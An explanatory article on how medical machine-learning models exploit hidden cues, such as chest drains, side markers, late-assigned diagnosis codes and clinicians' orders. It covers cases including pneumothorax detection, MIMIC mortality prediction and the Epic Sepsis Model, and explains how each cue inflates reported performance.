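In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and a chest drain lets it out. The condition can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so a detector is most useful for patients who do not have a drain yet.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH archive of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in images without a chest drain, and then recorded which test images showed one. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network's positive predictions were correct 90 percent of the time when there was a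 drain and 60 percent when there was not.

Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80 percent had chest drains, so the overall score mostly reflected results for treated patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a single label covers groups of cases that nobody has recorded separately and a good average hides poor results in one of them.

A shortcut is only one possible cause of poor performance on a subgroup. The same researchers examined a hip-fracture model with an overall AUROC of 0.994. It detected 98 percent of all fractures but only 90 percent of the subtle ones, which made up 6 percent of the total. Subtle fractures are rare and hard to see, so the model could miss them without relying on any cue.

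Metal plates and screws in limb X-rays are a less clear-cut case. Stanford's MURA dataset of bone and joint X-rays uses a single "abnormal" label for fractures, worn joints and surgical hardware. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model had an AUROC of 0.98 for images with hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 overall. A model that detects hardware is doing the task as defined. But the surgeon who put the hardware there already knows about it, and detecting it is weak evidence of whether the model would find a new fracture.

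The team also tried to find hidden groups automatically, by clustering the pneumothorax images according to the network's internal description of each one. In the cluster with many errors, 17 percent of the images had a drain, compared with 84 percent in the cluster with few errors. The same method failed on the limb X-rays, where the share of images with hardware was nearly the same in both clusters (29 and 26 percent).

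### How the comparison group changes the gap

The difference in a model's AUROC between treated and untreated patients depends on which X-rays without a pneumothorax are used for comparison. For example, a model that detects only chest drains would have an AUROC of 1.0 when distinguishing patients with a pneumothorax and a drain from people with neither, but 0.5 if everyone in the comparison had a drain.

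If both groups had been tested against the same comparison images, the overall AUROC in the NIH test would be the average weighted by group size: 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The reported figure is 0.87, so the comparison images probably differed. The review of the errors still suggests worse performance on untreated patients, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is not a precise measure of how much the drain contributed.

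The same issue affects a newer test of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*) kept the image part of the model unchanged and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on its output. For pneumothorax on the NIH archive, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with a drain and 0.812 on images without.

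This gap of 0.028 is not comparable to the earlier 0.17. The newer drain group contained 1,692 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 10,494 without. Since all of them supposedly showed a drain, the drain could not help the model tell them apart. The model could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap in this test.

The drain labels were also unreliable. Non-experts had labelled drains in the images with a pneumothorax, and software had labelled them in the rest. According to these labels, 63 percent of the images with a pneumothorax and 46 percent of those without had a drain. A rule based on the drain alone would therefore have an AUROC of only (0.63 + 0.54) / 2, or about 0.59. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five unusual images, three had a drain that the software had missed. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the groups were not cleanly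 separated.

The researchers also looked inside the model for signs of a shortcut. They attached 17 probes at successive depths and measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. In earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues, adding artificial noise across an image affected confidence in early layers, while adding a small red square affected it in later ones. In MedCLIP, confidence on the pneumothorax task stayed low until the thirteenth block of layers and then rose, mostly for images with a pneumothorax. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

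Pedersen and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a shortcut based on a local object such as a drain. The evidence is weak, because the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local feature and might appear at the same depth. Confidence is also measured regardless of which answer the model gives, so a higher value for a healthy patient with a drain could mean higher confidence in the correct answer. The final probe was also overconfident, and its predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease. This overconfidence limits the probe's use in a clinic, but it could have causes other than the drain.

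### What happens when developers know about the drain

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which clinicians describe the model they want and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, develops it. In the pneumothorax task, the agent worked from a clinician's knowledge that drains could mislead the model. The model's reliance on drains, measured by partial correlation (the association that remains after accounting for other variables), dropped from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUROC on images without drains improved in every patient group tested.

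According to the user guide that the agent wrote for the finished model, the share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40 percent to 19 percent, close to the 16 percent expected if drains played no role. The model detected 68 percent of pneumothoraces in images without a drain and 55 percent in those with one, whereas models usually detect more when a drain is present. This is better for a screening tool, though the model still misses about a third of the untreated cases. The agent warns in the guide against using the model on patients who already have a drain.

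Faulty labels can make a model more likely to rely on the chest drain. The NIH labels came from radiology reports, and nobody checked them image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that some images labelled positive were taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible trace of the pneumothorax the model is supposed to find. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

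### Side markers on bone X-rays

The left-or-right letter on an X-ray often appears with the initials of the radiographer who took the image. Radiographers add these marks to every X-ray, whether or not anyone suspects a disease. The initials can still predict an abnormality if, for example, some radiographers work mostly in an emergency department and so see more fractures.

Physics World describes an experiment by Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and colleagues on 40,561 X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands from MURA. The team trained three networks to distinguish normal from abnormal images. One received the original images, another received images with a black box over the markers, and the last received only the markers:

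| Training and test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 |
| Markers covered | 0.857 |
| Markers alone | 0.638 |

The markers alone predicted the label better than guessing. A radiologist also examined 500 heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The network trained on original images emphasised the markers in 89 percent of them. After the team covered the markers, the network emphasised bones and other anatomy in 91 percent of heat maps.

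A new network trained on X-rays with the markers covered did slightly better than the original, so the images contained enough other information for the task. The scores therefore do not support the conclusion these heat maps might suggest, that the original network depended almost entirely on the markers. The experiment also does not show how far the original network's score would have fallen without the markers, because the team did not test that network on the covered images. Covering the markers was still a simple improvement here, since a side marker has no bearing on whether a bone is broken.

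### Captions written from the answer

People who prepare a dataset can also mark the lesion in words. In the colonoscopy captions that Nataraj and colleagues studied, the word for the lesion's size came from the reference outline.

These tests use the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted outline matches the reference. It is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, and here it runs from 0 to 100. The published colonoscopy model scored 77.2 with the correct caption and 63.2 with an empty one. Changing only the size word from "small" to "large" roughly quadrupled the area the model marked as a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. Words that had not appeared in training, such as "tiny" and "enormous", had similar effects.

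The captions helped mostly with small lesions. Across the colonoscopy and breast ultrasound images, they raised the score by 19 points for lesions covering less than 7 percent of the picture, but by less than 3 points for those covering more than 17.9 percent. Without a caption, the colonoscopy model tended to mark too much of the image. The word "small" removed false positives far from the polyp. Changing the threshold could not remove them without also removing the polyp. Small polyps are also the ones doctors could most use help with.

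Of the 65 ultrasound captions for images with a lesion, 30 included the word "benign" or "malignant", and the word was always correct. The size word alone recovered 31 percent of the captions' benefit on these images, and adding the diagnosis word raised this to 70 percent.

To test whether the training captions had caused this dependence, Nataraj and colleagues retrained one of the models on captions without the size word. The retrained versions ignored the word when it appeared in a test. They were also better at outlining lesions from the image alone, by 2.4 points on colonoscopy, 8.4 on ultrasound and 11.3 on chest X-rays, where the lung zones served as the size word. Models apparently learn less about judging a lesion's size from the image when the training captions supply it.

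This also makes the benefit of text look larger than it is. On chest X-rays, the published model scored 83.4 with its caption and 60.2 with an empty one, a difference of 23 points. But a model trained without any text scored 79.2, only about 4 points below the published model with its caption.

A clinician's description could still help a model find a lesion. The researchers did not test descriptions that clinicians wrote in ordinary practice, which would be less exact and often missing. They built a model that estimated the lesion's size from the image, and it scored 74.6 on colonoscopy, 2.6 points below the published model with its caption.

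### Poor records of known cues

People who download a dataset often can't tell that others have found such marks in it. Later researchers, for example, made the drain labels for the NIH archive. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) calls such additions research artifacts and notes that the original documentation often does not mention them. The creators of CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, first published it without the recommended datasheet, a document describing how a dataset was made and its limits. Some of them later helped to write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it.

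Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a living review, a public database that researchers keep updating as they find problems. Its first version links 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays to 24 research artifacts. The artifacts include extra annotations and derived datasets as well as evidence of shortcuts, so the total doesn't measure how many shortcuts were found or what share of datasets contain one.

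The review's scheme for classifying cues groups drains, pen marks, text on the image and the patient's position together, separate from effects of the scanner. One of its example images is a fetal ultrasound with "GA", for gestational age, printed on it. If the value was printed too, a model asked to estimate the age of the fetus could read the answer.

Listing known cues in one place would let a researcher who works on skin images learn from a problem found in eye scans. But the database relies on other researchers to add what they find, and the current proposal has no way to check whether their entries are correct.

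## Diagnosis codes as inputs and as labels

Researchers sometimes overlook a cue even when a dataset's documentation mentions it. The papers that introduced MIMIC explain where its diagnosis codes come from, yet many researchers still give those codes to models meant to predict events during the same hospital stay. Others use the codes as labels, in which case a wrong or missing code does as much harm as one that arrives late.

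### How a hospital stay becomes a list of codes

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) assigns a code to each diagnosis. Doctors write and sign notes during a patient's hospital stay. After the patient leaves, a trained coder usually reads the notes and chooses the codes the hospital will use to claim payment. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds that the codes normally don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis, and that coding during the stay is rare.

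MIMIC provides only the final list of diagnosis codes. In an example from Ramadan and colleagues, a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain ends up with codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

Because diagnosis codes exist for payment, they describe the illness imperfectly. According to Albu and colleagues, hospitals may omit diagnoses or code them as more serious than they were, and some codes stand for conditions that doctors considered before settling on another diagnosis. The codes for an emergency visit may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in, while those for an inpatient stay may include unrelated chronic diseases.

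### Predicting death from codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019, and removed from the test data anyone who also appeared in the training data. Logistic regression, which gives each code a weight and adds the weights, reached an AUROC of 0.976. XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees, reached 0.973 and 0.971. In an earlier version of the paper, the models also received the patient's age and sex, and the AUROCs were the same to two decimal places.

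Ramadan and colleagues' split by date may have been a weaker test than it sounds. MIMIC shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy, so sorting patients by recorded date is close to random, as Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*. Ramadan's team does not mention correcting for the shift.

In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for palliative care by 98. The highest figure, 390, was for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, but its confidence interval runs from 29 to 5,284. The tree-based models relied heavily on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

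A code for brain death almost repeats the label. But doctors may discover a ruptured abdominal aneurysm, which multiplied the odds by 31, within hours of the patient's arrival, even though the coder enters it weeks later. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the diagnoses that doctors knew on the first day, so their result is a cue-only baseline. It shows that the codes are enough for a very high score, but not how far the score would fall if the model had only timely information.

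Some influential codes have no obvious connection with death. A superficial injury to the cornea was the seventeenth most important code for XGBoost, and Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable. In the earlier version, they gave the same explanation for uncomplicated haemorrhoids in the random forest. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the importance scores do not show whether a code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

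The study's abstract reports that 8,573 of the 180,640 patients died, or 4.7 percent, while its results section reports that 8,417 of the 422,534 admissions ended in death, or 2.0 percent. The rates differ mainly because many patients had several admissions. The numbers of deaths should match, since a patient can die only once, but they differ by 156 and the paper does not explain why. ACDIS's *Use of diagnostic codes in AI prediction models can inflate performance levels*, a news item for specialists in clinical documentation, repeats only the patient figure.

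The death rate per admission is the relevant one for a model that predicts at each admission. Suppose a model flags 90 percent of the admissions that end in death and 10 percent of the others. About 16 percent of its alarms would be correct at a death rate of 2.0 percent, and about 31 percent at 4.7 percent, although the AUROC would be the same.

### How often published models use the codes

To find out how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies of prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV and selected the 50 with the most citations per year for each version. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that would happen during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40 percent) used diagnosis codes as inputs.

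Ramadan and colleagues say the dataset's documentation explicitly warns against this. The MIMIC-IV paper, for example, says the codes were assigned by "trained professionals after reviewing signed patient notes", so a researcher who read it would know that the codes come too late.

The 40 percent figure applies to well-cited studies of one hospital's data and counts any use of the codes, regardless of how much each model gained from them. A model might have gained very little from a diabetes code alone but could have gained a lot from a code for cardiac arrest. In an earlier version of their paper, Ramadan and colleagues called it "very unlikely" that the problem was confined to MIMIC. In the version published in *JAMA Network Open*, they still suspect that private datasets are at least as badly affected, but acknowledge that they have no findings to support this.

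### Which codes are fair inputs

Ramadan and colleagues accept that some diagnoses are fair inputs. Codes for lasting conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure often carry over from earlier visits, so a model can safely use them. Doctors also recognise a burn or a broken limb soon after the patient arrives. But researchers using MIMIC cannot check when the hospital knew about a diagnosis from the current stay.

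Codes from an earlier admission avoid most of this difficulty, although a hospital may still change them while it settles the bill with an insurer. Another possible source is the problem list, where doctors track a patient's conditions during care. Each entry would need a reliable time, however, and MIMIC does not include the list.

American hospitals also mark whether a condition was present on admission, but this mark is not a reliable way to select fair codes because it doesn't show when the doctors learned of the condition. Coders add it after they have assigned the codes, and they may correctly mark a pneumonia as present on arrival even if the doctors discovered it on the third day. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting information by when the hospital's system stored it.

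Diagnosis codes can also leak information when researchers use them to select patients. Albu and colleagues describe a model meant to make predictions for heart patients throughout their stay. If researchers select those patients by their discharge codes, the hospital cannot apply the same rule on the first day, because the codes do not exist yet. The test then covers a group that the hospital could not have identified at prediction time, even if none of the model's inputs leaks information. Albu and colleagues suggest selecting patients by the reason for admission or by codes from earlier stays.

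### Labels made from keywords

When the code is the label, its late arrival is less of a problem, because a label may come from after the prediction. But it must describe the right patient at the right time. Bui and colleagues checked this for a published dataset that combines 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 MIMIC patients with information from their health records. Two of them had worked on the study that the dataset came from.

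The dataset has labels for eight conditions, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and fracture. Bui and colleagues retrieved the patients' original codes and found a rule that reproduced all eight labels for all but two patients. The rule searched for a keyword in the titles of the diagnosis codes from a single admission for each patient. It then applied the result to all of that patient's X-rays, including those from other admissions years earlier or later.

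Only 36.0 percent of the X-rays had labels from their own admission. When the team applied the same rule to each X-ray's own admission, at least one label changed for 36.8 percent of the X-rays. Among those labelled as pneumonia, 18 percent got the label from a later admission and had no pneumonia code from their own. A model that found no pneumonia in such an image could have been correct but scored as wrong.

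The keywords caused a separate problem. The labels for pneumonia, bronchitis, arthritis and scoliosis mostly matched suitable diagnoses, but the other four did not:

| Label | Patients labelled positive | Share with a suitable diagnosis | What else the rule picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 918 | 75.6% | Osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture" |
| Lung cancer | 2,822 | 14.4% | Cancers anywhere in the body |
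| Tuberculosis | 315 | 11.1% | Reactions to the tuberculin skin test, and past disease |
| Lung infection | 336 | 5.4% | Infections elsewhere in the body |

By these figures, about 35 of the 315 patients labelled with tuberculosis had a diagnosis of the disease.

Copying the labels also made the patient's identity a cue. Each patient had one set of 11 values from the health record, such as age, heart rate and blood counts, which was also repeated for all of that patient's X-rays. Few patients shared a set, so the values could identify most patients. If one of a patient's X-rays was in the training data and another in the test data, a model could match the values and repeat the label.

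Bui and colleagues measured performance with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, giving more weight to the first. Marking every X-ray positive for every label scored 0.282 on average. When X-rays were split at random into training and test sets, the best models using the health-record values scored 0.791. A lookup table that found a training X-ray with the same values and copied its label scored 0.788. When all of a patient's X-rays were kept on the same side of the split, the models' score fell to 0.280.

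Overlap between training and test data does not always affect scores this much. The duplicated brain scans that Vangala and colleagues studied hardly changed their networks' scores. In Bui and colleagues' data, a random split raised the score by only 0.021 compared with a split by patient when the labels came from each X-ray's radiology report. With codes from each X-ray's own admission, the models' advantage over calling everything positive was 0.131 on a random split, down from 0.509 with the copied labels, so most of the inflation came from the copied labels.

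A bad label can also make a model look less capable than it is. Bui and colleagues used an existing image model, RAD-DINO, to predict the lung cancer label. When they used codes from the right admission but kept the original keyword, which accepted any cancer, the AUROC was 0.650. When they limited the label to cancers that began in the lung or its airways, it rose to 0.818. The second task is different and may be easier, and RAD-DINO's original training had included nearly all of these X-rays, without labels. But there is little reason to expect a chest X-ray to reveal cancer elsewhere in the body.

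When the data were split by patient and the labels corrected, the best single source of information was the patient's age together with diagnoses from earlier admissions. Its F2 score was 0.371, compared with 0.240 for RAD-DINO and 0.193 for the original health-record values. Earlier diagnoses are a fair input in terms of timing, but some of their success may come from coders carrying codes over from one visit to the next. If so, the model is predicting the coder's list as well as the disease. The corrected labels cannot be used to test this, because they also come from codes and no clinician checked them.

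### Patients who have the disease but no code

Correcting the keywords does not help a patient whose disease nobody has recorded. Leaving aside wrong codes, a code appears only if the patient has the disease and somebody recognises and records it. A model trained to predict codes therefore learns the chance of disease multiplied by the chance that a person with the disease gets a recorded diagnosis.

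Consider two invented clinics. Clinic B has more disease, but clinic A diagnoses 90 percent of its cases and clinic B only 30 percent:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Patients with the code | 90 | 60 |
| Disease among patients without the code | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 140 of 940 (14.9%) |

A model trained on the codes would give patients at clinic A the higher score, 0.09 against 0.06. A health service that used these scores to decide which undiagnosed people to test would start with clinic A, where almost no undiagnosed cases remained. Testing the model against the recorded codes would not reveal the mistake.

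Measuring this effect requires blood tests from people whose doctors had no reason to order one. UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from every participant on joining, between 2006 and 2010. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the results for 186,449 participants with their medical records. They looked for blood sugar in the diabetes range, poor kidney function and anaemia, a low level of haemoglobin in the blood. They then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test, using information such as age and recent contact with doctors but never the blood results themselves:

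| Condition | Abnormal result but nothing on record | Of these, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

The last column compares two models, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on blood tests, that each chose 10 percent of the undiagnosed participants for testing. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 26 percent fewer people with abnormal results than the model trained on blood tests. For anaemia, the model trained on diagnoses needed 15 tests to find one case, compared with 11 for the model trained on blood tests and 33 for random selection.

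Only part of this gap comes from the label, because the two models also learned from different groups of people. The model trained on blood tests learned only from people without a diagnosis, the group in which it would be used, while the other learned from everyone. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained another model on everyone, counting a person as positive if either the record or the blood test indicated the disease. The model trained on records alone found 8 to 20 percent fewer cases than this one. This comparison better estimates the effect of missing diagnoses, since only the label changed.

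Recording also followed patterns that a model could learn. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 99 percent of those whose doctor had tested it in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39 percent of the others. Some of that testing must have been routine care for patients who already had the diagnosis. Even so, a model trained on the records can learn to predict diabetes more often for people who already appear to be under a doctor's care.

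The groups that doctors overlook can differ from those a researcher expects. *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* warns that a model "may predict documentation rather than illness", and that young people with less access to care may be under-recognised. In the UK Biobank data, however, doctors recorded anaemia within five years more often in the most deprived participants than in the least deprived (by 11 percentage points), and more often in non-white than in white participants (by 14 points). The severity of the anaemia did not explain these differences.

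For diabetes, the entire gap between the two models came from non-white participants. The model trained on records found 32 percent of their undiagnosed cases, and the model trained on blood tests found 89 percent. But the second model did so by selecting 74 percent of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3 percent of those selected had an abnormal result. Jeong and colleagues also note that this blood test can read higher in South Asian and Black people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra cases may not be diabetes.

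A doctor may reasonably decide not to record a borderline result, since a single abnormal test does not establish a diagnosis. Of the still undiagnosed participants with anaemia who were retested a few years later, only 26 percent were still in the abnormal range. But the gap between the models grew under stricter thresholds, to 48 percent for more severe anaemia and 32 percent for higher blood sugar, when it should have narrowed if borderline results explained it.

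### Later diagnoses as a test

Researchers often test a prediction model by waiting to see who gets a diagnosis. This avoids leakage from the future, but the diagnosis may only record a disease the patient already had. In one study, 48 percent of the participants whose diabetes first appeared in the records within a year of joining already had blood sugar in the diabetes range when they joined. A model that identified these people would seem to have predicted diabetes when it had detected existing cases.

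The labels used for testing can also change which model looks best. For anaemia, Jeong and colleagues compared the model trained on blood tests with one trained on diagnoses from the following five years. The blood-test model's AUROC was 0.08 higher when both models were scored against blood tests, but 0.06 lower when they were scored against later diagnoses. A researcher who relied on later diagnoses would therefore have chosen the model that was worse at detecting anaemia. Later diagnoses are a reasonable substitute for the blood test in diabetes, which doctors record quickly and almost completely.

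## Clinicians' orders and treatments as cues

Diagnosis codes reach the record too late for most predictions. An order for a test or drug appears as soon as a doctor places it, so a model can use it without relying on information recorded after the time of prediction. But the order also reveals what the doctor was thinking.

Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient and suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, and the order enters the record. A model trained on similar records then raises the patient's sepsis risk score, because sepsis often follows such an order. If the patient does have sepsis, the prediction is correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

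### What the timing of a blood test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the mere existence of an order helped predict whether the patient would be alive three years later, after allowing for age, sex and race. Patients with an order usually had worse survival, but for 22 tests they had better survival. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

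The time of a test order could predict survival better than the test result. Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal but whose doctor had ordered the test at 4 a.m., 85.4 percent were alive three years later. For tests ordered at 4 p.m., the figure was 93.0 percent for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4 percent for those with a high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. The interval between tests was also predictive. Survival was 78.9 percent among patients who had a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and at least 95 percent among those who had an abnormal count after a gap of a year or more.

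Agniel and colleagues then compared models that used the timing of the orders with models that used the results. For 174 kinds of test, at least one of the two models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. The timing model did better than the results model for 118 of these. Each model used only one kind of test, so the study does not show that timing would predict survival better than a full set of results. Some of the effect may be biological, since certain blood values change over the day. Even so, a model given only test results and their times indirectly receives information about how concerned the doctor was.

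### Predicting death from the first day's charges

A hospital's list of charges for a patient shows what staff did but not what they found. It may show, for example, that they tested for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but not the result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used such lists to build what amounts to a cue-only baseline for clinicians' actions. Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The model received basic facts about the patient and the admission, and the charges from the first calendar day, but no test results, vital signs or notes.

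| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC of a published model with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat the scores in the middle column before anyone claims it can guide a doctor's decisions about individual patients. A model that only matches those scores may be "looking over" the clinician's shoulder.

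The two models differ more than it appears from their scores. For deaths, using the full record cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 11 in 100 to 5 in 100. The comparison is rough, because the published model came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. Charges also reflect more than the doctor's suspicions. A ventilator charge, for instance, would reveal how ill the patient is.

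A model that relies on orders can also mislead doctors. In an example from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. The model may still give the patient a high risk score because of the order. A doctor who trusts the score might then look for a problem that only the order had suggested.

### Treatment that hides the risk

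Treatment can also make a high-risk patient look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule and treated asthma as a sign of low risk might have sent these patients home without the treatment that made them appear safe.

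The doctor's action was an input to the model in the sepsis example, but here it changed the label, because patients who might otherwise have died survived. The asthma rule would improve the model's score on a held-out test, since the patients in the test data had received the same care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients, because they could not tell what other dangerous rules the networks contained. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

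Caruana and colleagues later found the same rule in one of the project's datasets, using a newer kind of model that graphs the effect of each input. This model also predicted a lower risk when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably skip the test when a patient looks healthy, so a missing result can also be a cue.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

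The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool from Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software. The first version uses a form of logistic regression to regularly give each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold their hospital has chosen. The model's inputs include antibiotics.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63 when they tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021. Malcom reports the researchers' explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the university's medical centre. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which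 cases doctors would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to those of the federal health agencies.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations. The model sent alerts for almost one in five patients, but only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It flagged 33 percent of the sepsis cases.

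### Scores before and after doctors act

A patient may meet the formal criteria for sepsis hours after a doctor has started treating it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how well the model did before doctors had acted. It used the model's scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

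The researchers recorded when each patient first met the criteria for sepsis. They also recorded the first order for any of four things that suggest a doctor suspects it: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria.

They then calculated the AUROC three times, each time using the highest score that a patient had received up to a certain point:

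| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, so it is a poor measure of prediction. The 0.62 nearly matches the 2021 result. Malcom writes that the 2021 team had removed scores given after a clinician intervened, but Kamran and colleagues describe that team's test as using scores from before onset, which fits the result better.

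Before clinicians had placed any orders, the model was not useful for predicting sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 5 percent had sepsis, the same rate as among all patients in the study.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* and an article in Becker's Hospital Review both misread the AUROC, reporting that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time. The 87 percent is the share of patient pairs that the model ranked correctly. The model would have triggered an alert for 79 percent of patients with sepsis.

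The mistake matters more when the AUROC is low. For the model's scores from before a blood culture, the AUROC was 0.53, which both articles also report as 53 percent of patients. A reader might conclude that the model finds about half of the cases early, but an AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing.

That figure comes from a separate analysis of each kind of order. Using only scores from before a blood culture lowered the AUROC the most, from 0.62 to 0.53, while using only those from before fluids hardly changed it (0.61). Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect the larger drop if the model relied on their suspicion. But doctors also tend to order tests before treatments, and earlier predictions are harder for any model.

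### Whether the model simply had less information

Kamran and colleagues considered this rival explanation. A typical patient's record held 22 orders of all kinds at the time of the first order that suggested sepsis, and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria.

The researchers divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders already in the record when treatment began. In every group, the model's predictions were less accurate before treatment than before the sepsis criteria were met, so the drop is not confined to patients with almost empty records. The gap was smaller where the record held more orders. These results do not rule out the rival explanation, because within each group the later scores were still based on more data than the earlier ones.

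In a second, more informative comparison, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before the criteria were met to 0.51 for those made before the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15. If predicting earlier lowers any model's AUROC by as much as it lowered the simple model's, then it caused more than half of the Epic model's drop, and the remaining 0.06 may have come from that model's use of orders. This division is rough, because the two models differed in other ways and nursing scores can also reflect concern about a patient. Kamran and colleagues also conclude that both causes probably contributed.

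### How the length of a stay affects the score

Using each patient's highest score is also a problem because a patient whom the model scores for longer has more chances to get a high score, even if the scores mean nothing.

In the Michigan data, patients who developed sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. With a new score every 20 minutes, a typical patient with sepsis would have about 15 scores and a typical patient without it about 258. If all the scores were independent random numbers, each of the 273 would be equally likely to be the highest. The patient with sepsis would have the highest score in only 15 / 273 of pairs, so the AUROC would be about 0.05.

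Counting all scores until discharge reverses the advantage, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. They would have about 804 scores each, and the same random numbers would give an AUROC of 804 / 1,062, or 0.76. A real patient's scores change slowly, so the true effect must be much smaller, but it would still raise the 0.87 and lower the other two figures.

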